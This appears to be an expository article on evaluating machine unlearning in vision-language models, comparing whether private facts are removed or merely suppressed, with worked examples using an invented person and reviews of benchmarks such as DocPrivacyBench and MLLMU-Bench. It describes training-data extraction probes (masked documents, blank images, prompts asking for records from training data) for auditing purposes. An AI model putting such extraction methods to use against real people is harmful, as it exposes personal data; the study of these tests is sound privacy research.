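# Testing whether unlearning removes a private fact from a vision-language model or only blocks one way of asking for it

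## What unlearning should do to a private fact, and how a fact is tested

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Companies train these models on enormous collections of web pages and pictures, which include personal information such as faces, names, home addresses and dates of birth. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data or facts. Researchers call the examples whose content the model should forget the forget set, and those whose content it should keep the retain set. Training the whole model again without the forget set would achieve this, but retraining after deletion requests is often impractical, according to *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore adjust the finished model, and someone then has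 to check whether the fact is gone.

The requests come from privacy law, where Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to demand deletion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, read this right as covering information in training samples. The person making a request can't control how strangers will later question the model. The model may stop giving an address in reply to a name but still give it to someone who uploads a photo taken in the street, a danger that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) have in mind in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*. A company that tested only the name would then tell the person, in good faith but wrongly, that the model no longer gives out the address.

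### Two routes to one birthplace

Dorte Vinkel is an invented woman born in Odense, Denmark. Researchers generate a face for her, write some twenty questions and answers about her life, and fine-tune a vision-language model (train it a little further) on this small set. The model now answers "Odense" when shown her photo and asked "Where was this person born?", and also when asked "Where was Dorte Vinkel born?" without a photo.

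The photo passes through three parts of the model. A vision encoder turns it into lists of numbers that describe its visual features. A connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the question together to produce the answer. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this as the general architecture of these models. The name goes straight into the language model.

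So the photo question takes two steps, from the face to Dorte and from Dorte to Odense, while the name question takes only the second. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured how much the extra step reduces accuracy. They asked 14 models factual questions about pictures and counted only the questions where the model had correctly identified the subject. Eleven of the 14 still did worse from the picture than a language model did from the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that many unlearning studies use, got 19% right from pictures, while its underlying language model got 30% right from names.

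The reason seems to be that the two routes join late in the LLaVA models. The language model forms a representation of the picture's subject only in its middle layers, after the early layers that look up facts about a named subject. When Venhoff and colleagues copied the early-layer outputs for the name into the LLaVA models, they recovered on average 35% of the lost accuracy. Copying the same outputs to randomly chosen positions recovered 16%, so the late join is part of the explanation but probably not all of it. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, use mostly the same layers for both kinds of input.

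Six of the methods surveyed in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) change only the vision encoder. After such an edit, the model may no longer give the private fact when shown the person's photo, but its answer to a text-only question cannot change, because text never passes through the vision encoder. The usual term for this outcome is association removal, meaning that the link from the picture to the fact is cut but the model still gives the fact when asked about the person by name.

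An edit inside the language model, at the point where it retrieves the birthplace from the name, will stop the model from answering the text question. It will also stop the model from answering the photo question if both routes run through the edited weights (the numbers that training sets). In a LLaVA-type model they may not, and anyone with a photo of Dorte could still get the answer "Odense". A third possibility is an edit that changes only the reply. The model learns to say "I can't answer that" to a question about Dorte's birthplace, but both routes remain intact, and a question asked in a different form may get past the refusal.

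Cutting the chain too early also blocks access to facts the model should keep. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) considers a request to delete someone's date of birth while the model goes on answering questions about the same person's hobbies. If the model can no longer identify Dorte from her photo, it can't use the photo to answer questions about her hobbies either.

### Removal, suppression and the retrained reference

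Unlearning is judged against a retrained reference, which is a model trained by the same recipe without the forget set. For Dorte, the reference uses the same starting model and the same fine-tuning, minus her twenty questions and answers. A probe is any question, with or without an image, that tests whether a model holds the fact. The fact has been removed if no probe recovers it more often from the unlearned model than from the reference. It has only been suppressed if some probes no longer recover it but at least one other still recovers it more often than from the reference.

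An unlearned model must be compared with the reference, not with a score of zero, because a model that was never trained on facts about Dorte can still guess. Given a choice of Odense, Lima, Nairobi and Osaka, it will probably pick Odense because her name sounds Danish. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained references without 100 multiple-choice questions on science and general visual reasoning, and these references still answered between 77% and 85% of those questions correctly. An unlearned model that scores 80% on such questions may therefore have already forgotten everything it learned from them. A score of 30% probably indicates collapse, which is damage so general that the model also fails on questions it should still answer.

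Khan and colleagues treat the reference as an imperfect standard. The retain set may hold related information, such as a brother of Dorte's who is also from Odense, the result depends on one training recipe, and other models trained without the forget set would be equally legitimate. Their study quantifies the distance to the reference.

Some researchers do not aim for removal in this sense. Ma and colleagues define unlearning for vision-language models as forgetting the information associated with a picture, and leave text-only questions to research on language models. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) aims to remove the cross-modal association but keep the underlying knowledge. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) sets a much wider aim, that the information should not be recoverable from any textual, visual or relational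 evidence. A question about the home town of Dorte's sister might count as relational. Association removal is a form of suppression by the definition above. It protects a stranger in a street photo, but not someone with a well-known name who wants an address gone.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a single probe recovers Odense reliably more often from the unlearned model than from the reference, the fact is still there, even if every other probe fails. But failed probes cannot prove that the fact is gone, however many there are, because another wording or camera angle may succeed. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of invented authors for text-only models, cites a stronger result by Thudi and colleagues (2022), which is that in certain scenarios nobody can audit unlearning, even with a record of the whole training run.

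A success counts only if it is a difference in rates, rather than one lucky answer, and if the probe does not supply the answer. Lin and colleagues trained unlearned models further on parts of the forget data. For a method called SLUG, 1% of that data was enough to undo more than 80% of the forgetting, but some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the new training. A fair comparison would further train the retrained reference on the same 1%.

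A model may also answer a question about a photo wrongly because it failed to recognise the face, even if it still holds the fact. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models that had not undergone unlearning on 1,257 questions about the subject of a picture. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else, and 84.9% of those mistakes disappeared once the question named the subject. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly two thirds of all errors as cases where the models could produce the fact when given the name. A wrong answer to a photo is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing, and a tester needs the model's score on the same photos from before the unlearning.

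All of this assumes that a reference exists. For Dorte, making one takes one more fine-tuning run, since researchers wrote everything the model ever saw about her. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) gives the same reason for relying on TOFU's invented authors. A reference is much harder to make for a fact about a real person that the model learned in pre-training (the first and by far the largest stage of training). Outside researchers do not have the original data, and *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is meant for that situation. A developer who does have the data would need to find every page that states or implies the fact and then pay for the entire training again. Khan and colleagues state that no retrained model exists for such knowledge.

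Researchers then compare the unlearned model's score with its score before unlearning, or with the rate that guessing would give. These comparisons can still expose suppression. If an unlearned model produces someone's exact house number, no reference is needed to see that the fact remains. But the comparisons cannot show that a lower score has fallen to what it would have been if the person had never been in the data.

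Testing on invented people also has a drawback. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same unlearning on fine-tuned and pre-trained facts. The fine-tuned facts dropped sharply within the first pass over the forget set, while the pre-trained ones decayed much more slowly. A method that deletes an invented person like Dorte may therefore do much worse on a real one.

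### Three contrasts between probes

Most of the experiments that try to tell removal from suppression ask for one fact in two ways and compare the results.

| Contrast | One form of the question | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Masked or unmasked | Dorte's identity card with the birthplace covered: "What is this person's place of birth?" | The same card and question with nothing covered |
| Image or text | Her photo: "Where was this person born?" | No picture: "Where was Dorte Vinkel born?" |
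| Classification or generation | "Was Dorte Vinkel born in Odense, Aalborg, Esbjerg or Randers?" | "Where was Dorte Vinkel born?" |

A model can read the answer off an intact card, but when the line with the answer is covered, it has to draw the answer from its weights or guess from the rest of the card. Masking can also hide a cue to who the person is, such as the name or the face, which tests how much of a hint the model needs.

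To compare image and text questions, Liu, Chen and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. In the example used here, these are Dorte Vinkel, place of birth and Odense. They then build two questions that share the relation and answer and differ only in whether an image or text identifies the subject. These pairs make it possible to measure cross-modal transfer, which is how much forgetting trained with one kind of input carries over to the other.

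A classification probe shows the model the right answer among several, and the model only has to rank it above the others. A generation probe requires the model to produce the answer itself. A fill-in probe, such as "Dorte Vinkel was born in ____", falls between the two. Lin and colleagues found that results can differ widely between such formats. After unlearning with RAZOR, which in their tests changed only the vision encoder, a model failed to name three celebrities in 94% of their photos. Yet when asked whether a photo showed that celebrity, it correctly answered yes 93% of the time. This may be suppression, but a model that tends to answer yes would score the same. Because the celebrities were learned in pre-training, there is no reference model without them to show how often it would answer yes. The unlearned model also named people it should have kept in only 40% of their photos, down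 from 81%.

### How the answers turn into scores

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of scores that several later studies share. Accuracy, used for classification, is the fraction of questions answered correctly. Exact match, used for fill-in probes, counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the recorded one, so a strict version would reject "Odense, Denmark" where the record says "Odense".

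Free answers need something looser, and the common choice is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The recall version, which MLLMU-Bench and TOFU both use, divides the length of that series by the length of the true answer. Let the true answer be "Dorte Vinkel was born in Odense", six words:

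- "Dorte Vinkel was born in Lima" shares five words in order, and 5/6 = 0.83.
- "Odense" shares one word, and 1/6 = 0.17.

The false answer gets a ROUGE-L score five times as high as the true one. A drop in ROUGE-L after unlearning can therefore mean that the model's answers have become shorter, and a high score can mean that the model still gives the expected sentence but with the wrong city. MLLMU-Bench also has GPT-4o grade factual accuracy from 1 to 10, which should catch both cases.

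The scores a model can get without knowing the fact also differ between probes. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, guessing a city for a blank gives close to nothing, and ROUGE-L rewards stock phrases. A model that scores 40% on classification and 20% on fill-in has therefore not necessarily retained more of the information under classification. Each score should be compared with the reference's score on the same probe.

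### The unlearning methods

The methods in the later experiments all work from the questions and answers in the forget set. Their objectives don't guarantee that the effect will spread to questions built differently, so suppression is unsurprising.

Ordinary training lowers a loss $L(S,w)$: the average, over the examples in a set $S$, of how improbable a model with weights $w$ finds the words of the right answer. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set $S_F$, which is the same as minimising

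$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(S_F, w).$$

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set $S_R$:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w).$$

KL minimisation is a closely related method that replaces the added term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because an answer can always become less probable. Zhang and colleagues attribute collapse to this, because the updates continue long after the answer is gone and the model ends up producing gibberish.

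Their remedy, negative preference optimisation, lets the push die away. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Differentiating it gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$ it has fallen to 0.18 by the time the answer is ten times less probable than before.

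Refusal training replaces the answers to the forget-set questions with "I don't know" or something similar, then trains the model in the ordinary way on these and the retain set. Maini and colleagues call this preference optimisation, and Chew and colleagues call it IDK. It teaches the model a new reply, and Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell from a refusal whether the information is still in the model.

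Chew and colleagues describe two methods that act on more than the wording of the answer. SCRUB freezes a copy of the original model as a teacher, then trains the working model to move its predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. RMU steers the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) at one chosen layer toward a random vector for forget-set questions, and holds them in place for retain-set questions.

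*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MANU, which ranks the neurons of the vision and language parts by their importance for the forget set relative to the retain set, and sets the weights of the top few percent to zero. The researchers designed it because earlier methods had removed facts for image questions but left them in place for text questions. Yet three of its four measures of importance record how differently a neuron responds to the two kinds of input, and are zero for a neuron that responds equally to both. A neuron that links both Dorte's photo and her name to Odense could therefore rank low and not be pruned.

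## Documents with the answer covered or missing

A model that has forgotten Dorte Vinkel should still read "Odense" off her intact identity card. A tester who counted that answer as failed unlearning would penalize models that had forgotten her but could still read, and would pass a model that had lost the ability to read. Intact documents are therefore useful for checking whether a model can still read after unlearning, but not for testing what it remembers.

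In *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found a faint sign of memory on intact documents. They fine-tuned a model on invoices and tested it on new ones. It answered 85.9% of the questions correctly when the invoice came from a company in the training set and 76.5% when it did not. Before fine-tuning, it had scored almost the same on both groups. The gap could come from remembered names and tax numbers or from knowing where a familiar company puts things on its invoices, and a tester has to cover part of the invoice to find out which.

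Covering the answer on the card tests the model's memory of that one fact, while covering Dorte's name, her photo or the surrounding text shows which of these cues the model relies on. Replacing the card with a blank sheet or an unrelated photo shows what answer the model gives without any evidence, which may well be somebody else's birthplace.

### Whiting out the answer

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tested whether self-supervised image models could infer part of a training picture from the rest. A model that can identify the foreground object from a patch of background has either memorised that picture or learned which objects usually appear with such backgrounds. The study counts the inference as memorisation only if other models, trained on similar data without the picture, would be unlikely to make it.

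Tito and colleagues blurred the company's name on each invoice, deleted it from the machine-read text that their model also receives, and asked the model for the name. It answered correctly for 3.55% of invoices from companies in its training set and 0.17% of invoices from other companies. The 0.17%, about two invoices out of 1,178, should have been zero. The researchers suspect leftover text, since their code had missed a web address that contained a company's name.

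Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues ran a more careful version in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024). They used DocVQA, a public collection of scanned letters, tickets, reports and advertisements, with questions whose answers appear word for word on the page. They fine-tuned Donut (176 million weights), Pix2Struct in two sizes (282 million and 1.3 billion) and PaLI-3 (5 billion) on the DocVQA training set of about 40,000 samples. To limit overfitting, they used the model's loss on held-out documents to decide when to stop each run.

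They used text-recognition software to find every occurrence of an answer in the document and covered each one with a white box. Then they asked the model the original training question. Because the software sometimes misses a word, they checked about 5,400 answers by hand and threw out those that the procedure had failed to remove. They also threw out answers that a reader could easily work out, such as the total of a visible list of amounts, which left 4,654 answers.

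A right answer may still be an inference from the rest of the page. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of each model without the 4,654 samples, in effect a retrained reference for all of them at once, and gave it the same masked questions. If $E$ is the set of covered answers that the original model produces, and $G$ the set that the second copy produces, the number they attribute to memory is

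$$|M| = |E - G|,$$

the size of what is left of $E$ after taking out everything in $G$. For Donut at its highest image resolution this came to 63, or 1.4% of the samples. For Pix2Struct it was about 94. Some of these answers were personal, mostly people's names, travel destinations and serial numbers, and some of those occurred only once in the training set. With PaLI-3 at high resolution, the second copy could produce most of the same answers, so there was little left to attribute to memory.

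Subtracting sets like this probably overcounts a little. Two training runs on identical data would already disagree on some questions. Every answer that the original model happens to get and the second copy happens to miss goes into $M$, with no deduction for the reverse. As a check, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 models on different random subsets, so that each sample was in the training data of 25 and missing from that of the other 25. They then compared how often the two groups produced the covered answer:

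$$\mathcal{M}_E = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sample in training}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sample left out}).$$

Models without the sample rarely produced most of the answers in $M$. But the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a few of the 63 were probably luck. Few testers have the compute for this check, because a single Donut run at full resolution takes a day on 64 A100 GPUs.

As the researchers lowered the resolution used in training, Donut's count rose from 63 to 109, then 168 and finally 756, which is 16% of the samples. Their explanation is that when a model can't read the words on the page, memorizing the answers is an easier way to reduce its loss.

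The count can also miss facts. If Dorte's birthplace appears in two training documents and only one is among the 4,654 samples, the second copy of the model can still learn it from the other document, and the subtraction removes it from the count. Pinto and colleagues regard such answers as generalisation, and they describe Tito and colleagues' results in the same way, because a company's name recurs on many invoices. That is reasonable in a study of how models memorise single samples, but it would be a mistake in a test of unlearning. Someone who wants her birthplace deleted wants it gone however many documents contain it, so the reference model has to be trained without any of them.

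### Guesses and leftovers

Some private fields are easy to guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, re-examined the evidence that text-only models leak email addresses and phone numbers. They measured how much of the target $s$ the prompt $p$ already contains:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}.$$

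In the largest model, the email addresses it completed correctly had an average overlap of 0.90 with the preceding text, compared with 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. When the prompt gave a name and asked for the address, about 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, typically made up of the person's first and last name. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers tested only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they studied.

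The same thing can happen with a masked document. If Dorte's name is visible and her email address is covered, a model that has never seen her can guess her first and last name at a common provider and may be right. A document number makes a better test because it is much harder to guess. Luo and colleagues exclude the cases that are easy to guess. But the model may also have memorized an address that resembles its owner's name, and a comparison with the retrained reference can keep such cases while subtracting the correct guesses.

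The mask can also reveal information about the text it hides. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) studied redacted PDF files, where the exact positions of the remaining letters carry information about the hidden ones. For most of the vulnerable redactions in one collection of documents released under freedom-of-information law, this information cut the number of possible texts at least 14,000-fold, though it rarely left only one. A white box that fits tightly round a word similarly reveals the word's approximate length, since "Odense" needs a shorter box than "Copenhagen". Boxes of one standard size would avoid this.

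A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers put a "favorite number" on photos of people and trained a model only to identify the person. When they later tried to extract the number directly, they almost never succeeded. But the model's loss on the identification task depended on whether a photo carried that person's number or someone else's, so training had left a trace of the number. A model's failure to supply a covered answer may therefore mean only that it never learned to put the fact into an answer.

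### Which cue brings the answer back

Pinto and colleagues then covered more of the page and changed the question to see what the extracted answers depended on. With all text removed, leaving only the layout, logos and pictures, the number of answers extracted fell from 63 to 26 for Donut and from about 94 to 27 for Pix2Struct. Most of the personal details that could still be extracted occur more than six times in the training set. Rewording the question also lowered the counts considerably, though several personal details that occur only once could still be extracted. Rotating or shifting the page had less effect than rewording, and changing its brightness had even less.

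The researchers then asked the original questions about unrelated pages. Donut still gave 4 of the original answers and Pix2Struct 21, including a few people's names and area codes. When they showed the right page with an unrelated question, they extracted nothing. They conclude that the question matters more than the picture. The rewording results support this, but the second experiment is weak evidence, because a model asked for the date of a letter would have to ignore the question to give the sender's address.

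The same questions recovered no answers when paired with a plain black, white or averaged picture instead of an unrelated page. Pinto and colleagues suggest this is because such pictures are too unlike anything in the training data. A tester who tried only plain pictures would have wrongly concluded that these questions couldn't recover an answer without the right page.

### A model that reports the answer missing

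Pinto and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, Extraction Blocking. For every training sample, they add a copy in which a box covers the answer and the correct reply is "ANSWER NOT PRESENT". After training on both versions, Donut gave 2 memorised answers and the other three models gave none. Scores on new documents rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Rewording incoming questions, one of the alternatives they tried, left 38 answers extractable from Donut and lowered its score by 3.4 points.

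This approach is designed to suppress answers. The original page, question and answer all stay in the training data, so the model can still learn the answer, and it also learns when not to give it. There is weak evidence that the answers are still in the model. Donut gave none of them when the text was removed or the question was reworded, but it gave six, one of them personal, when the researchers brightened the masked page. These numbers are tiny, and changing the page can also weaken the comparison model, which would inflate the count. Pinto and colleagues also raise the concern that the stock reply might itself reveal that a document was in the training set.

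### Identity documents with nothing to read

None of these experiments involved unlearning a finished model, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Visual Evidence*, using blank and unrelated images. Their benchmark, DocPrivacyBench, is for models that extract fields from identity documents. They fine-tuned three open models, LLaVA-1.5, Xgen-Phi3 and Idefics2, separately on 5,000 documents from each of three sets. DocXPand-25k has fairly poor images of identity cards and passports, and IDNet has clear images of driver's licences. The third set is a version of IDNet in which a small number of the licences are shrunk into the corner of a white page. The models learned to return five fields, including three that count as private, which are family name, given name and document number.

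The image-driven test keeps the instruction the same and changes the picture, using only pictures that contain nothing to extract, such as a face cropped from an identity document or an unrelated photo. The prompt-driven test uses a blank picture and varies the wording across 1,300 prompts. Of these, 300 mention nobody (for example, "Name one specific example from your training data"). Another 500 supply a given name and the person's non-private fields, and the remaining 500 ask for the document number that goes with a given name.

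Xu and colleagues compare each output with a library of the identities in the training set, and count a leak if at least two of the three private fields match. A single match would be weak evidence, because a common name like "Michael" is bound to match someone among thousands of records. A given name together with the right document number is hard to produce by chance. The rule is weaker for the 1,000 prompts that already contain a name, since a model that repeats the name needs only one more match.

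Inexact matches can count. The similarity score finds the blocks of characters that two strings share, doubles their total length and divides by the combined length of the strings. "Dorte" and "Dorthe" share "Dort" and "e", which gives $2 \times 5/11 = 0.91$. That passes at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, but not at 1.0. A nine-digit number with one wrong digit scores 0.89.

The choice of threshold can decide the result. After training on the clear licences, LLaVA leaked in 91% of image-driven tests at a threshold of 0.8 and in 0.4% at 0.9, so nearly all the leaks counted at 0.8 were near misses. Some may be memorised records with errors, and others may be plausible inventions that happen to resemble one of the 5,000 records. Matching the same outputs against documents left out of training would show how often such chance matches occur, but Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

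Exact matches are more convincing, and on DocXPand-25k LLaVA produced them in 83.5% of image-driven tests and 64.4% of prompt-driven ones. The figures for Idefics2 were 18.9% and zero. Shrinking some of the licences in IDNet raised LLaVA's image-driven rate from 0.4% to 34.6%, and Idefics2's from 0.1% to 30.0%. As Pinto and colleagues found with resolution, the models memorised more when the training documents were harder to read.

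Models also differ in how often they decline to answer when the image is missing, regardless of what they remember. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models never declined a question without its image. Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 questions on spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 on counting. A model that usually declines could pass a blank-image test even if it still remembers the private fact.

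A model that does answer may be good at guessing. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) withheld the image from six open models, and their accuracy on its basic questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. But in *Look on Demand* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 57% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly without an image, well above chance. Guessing can considerably affect the results when a model chooses a birthplace from four options, but it has little effect when the model must give an exact document number.

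### Many leaks, few people

LLaVA had a leak rate of 83.5%, but it mostly recited the same few records. When Xu and colleagues showed it 1,000 random photos, it leaked 95.5% of the time, and all those leaks exposed just 32 people. With 1,000 cropped faces, it leaked 82.5% of the time and exposed 55 people. The model had trained on 5,000 documents, so each test exposed about 1% of them or fewer. Tito and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. When they asked for tax numbers that were not on the invoices, their model gave the same number 280 times. It belonged to a courier company in the training set.

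The rate estimates how likely a query is to expose somebody. The number of distinct people exposed is a minimum for how many the model can expose, and it tends to grow as the tester sends more queries. Neither figure measures the risk to Dorte in particular, because a blank page gives the tester no way to ask for her, and she turns up only if the model happens to produce her record. The cropped faces don't solve this, because a leak can match any record in the library, and Xu and colleagues show different images that brought out the same person's details.

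The two studies counted different answers as matches, which probably explains much of their disagreement about plain pictures. Pinto and colleagues asked for one recorded answer at a time and got none. Xu and colleagues accepted anyone's details, and LLaVA produced an exact match 95.3% of the time on the 300 prompts that mention nobody. The training also differed, since LLaVA went through its 5,000 documents 15 times, whereas Pinto and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

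### Seven attempts to stop the leaks

For the unlearning comparison, Xu and colleagues used LLaVA trained on DocXPand-25k and adopted a stricter rule, counting a leak only when both the given name and the document number matched exactly. They built the forget set from the pairs of name and number that the model had leaked when probed, not from requests to remove particular people.

Gradient ascent and SCRUB work as described earlier. A variant of gradient ascent adds a KL penalty on the same blank-image samples, without a separate retain set. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the reply "REDACTED" to the leaked name and number. False-label tuning trains it on random or deliberately wrong answers. Differential privacy adds noise during training and limits how much any one record can influence the model. Xu and colleagues applied it only to the private fields.

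Their own method, the Dynamic Relational Unlearning Framework (DRUF), keeps updating the forget set. It probes the model with images that contain no text, collects the pairs that leak, trains against them for a while and then probes again, because suppressing one record may bring out another. The training against a leaked pair takes place on a blank image. Let $K_a$ be the average KL divergence between the predictions of the working model and those of a frozen copy of the original, over the characters or word pieces of the name. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. $K_b$ is the same for the document number. The loss is

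$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda K_a K_b,$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model close to the frozen copy on normal documents and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Because of the product, the push on the name is proportional to how far the number has already moved, and the other way round. Xu and colleagues want to break up the pair without damaging everything else that the model knows about documents. The product can grow without limit, however, so the method depends on the retain term to prevent collapse.

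The last column below gives the average similarity between the model's output and the correct fields on normal, legible documents.

| Method | Image-driven leak rate | Distinct pairs leaked | Prompt-driven leak rate | Distinct pairs leaked | Extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 62 | 0.659 | 55 | 0.852 |
| DPO | 0.633 | 78 | 0.676 | 50 | 0.852 |
| False-label tuning | 0.428 | 90 | 0.175 | 35 | 0.852 |
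| Differential privacy | 0.268 | 25 | 0.199 | 16 | 0.873 |
| SCRUB | 0.049 | 34 | 0.029 | 4 | 0.837 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.001 | 2 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.259 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.119 |
| DRUF | 0.001 | 5 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.808 |

Gradient ascent stopped every leak, but the model's extraction score fell from 0.852 to 0.119. A model that can no longer return the fields of a card it is shown will not return them from memory either, so the absence of leaks does not show whether the records are gone.

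False-label tuning cut the image-driven rate by a third, but the number of distinct pairs rose from 62 to 90, so at least 28 pairs had not come out before. On this test, unlearning made matters worse for the people concerned. DPO hardly changed the rate and brought out at least 16 new pairs. Both methods probably weakened the records that the model recited most and left room for others, which is the problem that DRUF's repeated probing is meant to solve. The effect did not extend to the prompt-driven test, where false-label tuning reduced the number of pairs from 55 to 35.

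SCRUB reduced the image-driven rate by 92%, but it reduced the number of distinct pairs by less than half, from 62 to 34. People whose records are among those 34 have gained some protection, because an attacker now needs more attempts, but their records are still in the model.

DRUF best combines low leakage with working extraction, but it depends on careful tuning. The table's figures come from a run with three retain examples for every forget example. With two, the extraction score dropped to 0.291. In five repeated runs with a ratio of five to one, the average leak rate was below 0.1 after 1,000 steps, a much weaker result than 0.001. In a separate comparison, every method preserved almost all of the model's extraction ability. The image-driven rate there fell from 0.226 to 0.013 with negative preference optimisation, to 0.006 with DRUF's loss and a fixed forget set, and to zero with the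 full method, so most of the reduction did not require repeated probing.

### The same blank page in training and in the test

DRUF trains the model to forget using blank images, and the prompt-driven test also uses blank images. If the model had learned to handle blank pages differently, one would expect a leak rate of zero whether or not it had lost the records. The image-driven test is somewhat harder because it replaces the blank page with cropped faces. But faces from the same collection were also used to find the leaks that went into the forget set, so this test is not independent either.

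The tests lack an obvious case, Dorte's own card with only the document number covered. DRUF's retain term trains the model to treat ordinary documents as before, and its forget term trains it to behave differently when the page is blank. A card with one line hidden looks much more like an ordinary document than a blank page, so the old behaviour could well return. This attack is also realistic because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, someone who knows the layout of a driving licence or a public form can make an approximate copy of the original without the secret.

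One could test for removal by training a reference model without Dorte's card or any other document that gives her number, then comparing how often it and the unlearned model produce the number when shown the card with the number covered. Xu and colleagues did all their training on a single GPU, so training a reference model should be practical. Without that comparison, their results are good evidence that DRUF stops LLaVA from reciting records when there is nothing to read, but they don't show whether someone with a partial copy of the card could still get the missing information from the model.

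## Invented people asked about by face and by name

A tester needs Dorte Vinkel's photo or name to ask about her specifically. Benchmarks that ask this way mostly use invented people like her. Facts about these people enter a model only through fine-tuning, so a reference model retrained without them is easy to make. Researchers can also measure how often a model guesses correctly before fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues asked LLaVA their questions about 100 invented people before any fine-tuning, and its replies matched the private keywords in the correct answers 3.4% of the time.

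Three benchmarks from 2024 established this kind of test. For one of them, MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500 profiles with details such as birthplace, residence, job and hobbies, and gave each a generated face. For each profile, they ask seven questions with the photo and seven without, in multiple-choice, fill-in and free-answer formats. A model might forget a fact only for the exact photo and wording used in training, so they also show each face from new angles and reword the questions. They use another 153 profiles, of real celebrities, to check whether unlearning damages older knowledge.

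In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) added pictures of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They chose a face to fit each author's age, gender and ethnicity, then used the questions and answers in the author's biography to generate scenes with that face. This makes some facts easier to guess, because a face can hint at a birthplace and a picture based on a fact may show that fact. In FIUBench, Ma and colleagues avoided the hints from faces by pairing 400 generated faces at random with health records and criminal histories, and adding addresses, phone numbers and incomes. All 20 questions about each person come with the person's photo.

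### Forgetting from words, pictures or both

A company could use text alone to train a model to forget Dorte, so it wouldn't need her photo. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by running gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B, once with photos and text and once with text only. The result depended on the test format. On multiple-choice tests, each version forgot more on the kind of question that matched its training, with or without a photo. On fill-in and free-answer tests, the text-only version forgot more on both kinds of question.

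The text-only version also gave worse free answers about people it should have kept. Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearning through one kind of input makes the model worse at following instructions and keeping to the context. If so, part of the text-only version's apparent success at unlearning comes from worse writing. A model that writes badly scores lower on fill-in and free answers even if it retains the fact, but multiple choice only requires it to rank the options.

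The version with photos does not look selective either. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.7% to 44.4% for the people it should forget, and from 46.1% to 39.1% for those it should keep. Fill-in accuracy fell by 8.6 points for the people to forget and 8.9 for those to keep, and the factual grade for free answers fell by 3.4 points out of 10 for both groups. Such similar drops suggest general damage. Fill-in accuracy was only 25.8% before unlearning, so the model may not have learned the facts well.

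Idefics2, the second model in the study, seems to have forgotten more selectively. Its multiple-choice score fell by 17.5 points on the forget set and 7.0 on the retain set. But eight of its multiple-choice scores in that part of the results match LLaVA's to two decimal places, including both scores used to calculate the 7.0-point drop, so somebody probably copied them across by mistake. A model retrained on the retain set alone would be a useful reference here. Liu and colleagues trained one for their version of negative preference optimisation, but their main results leave out its scores.

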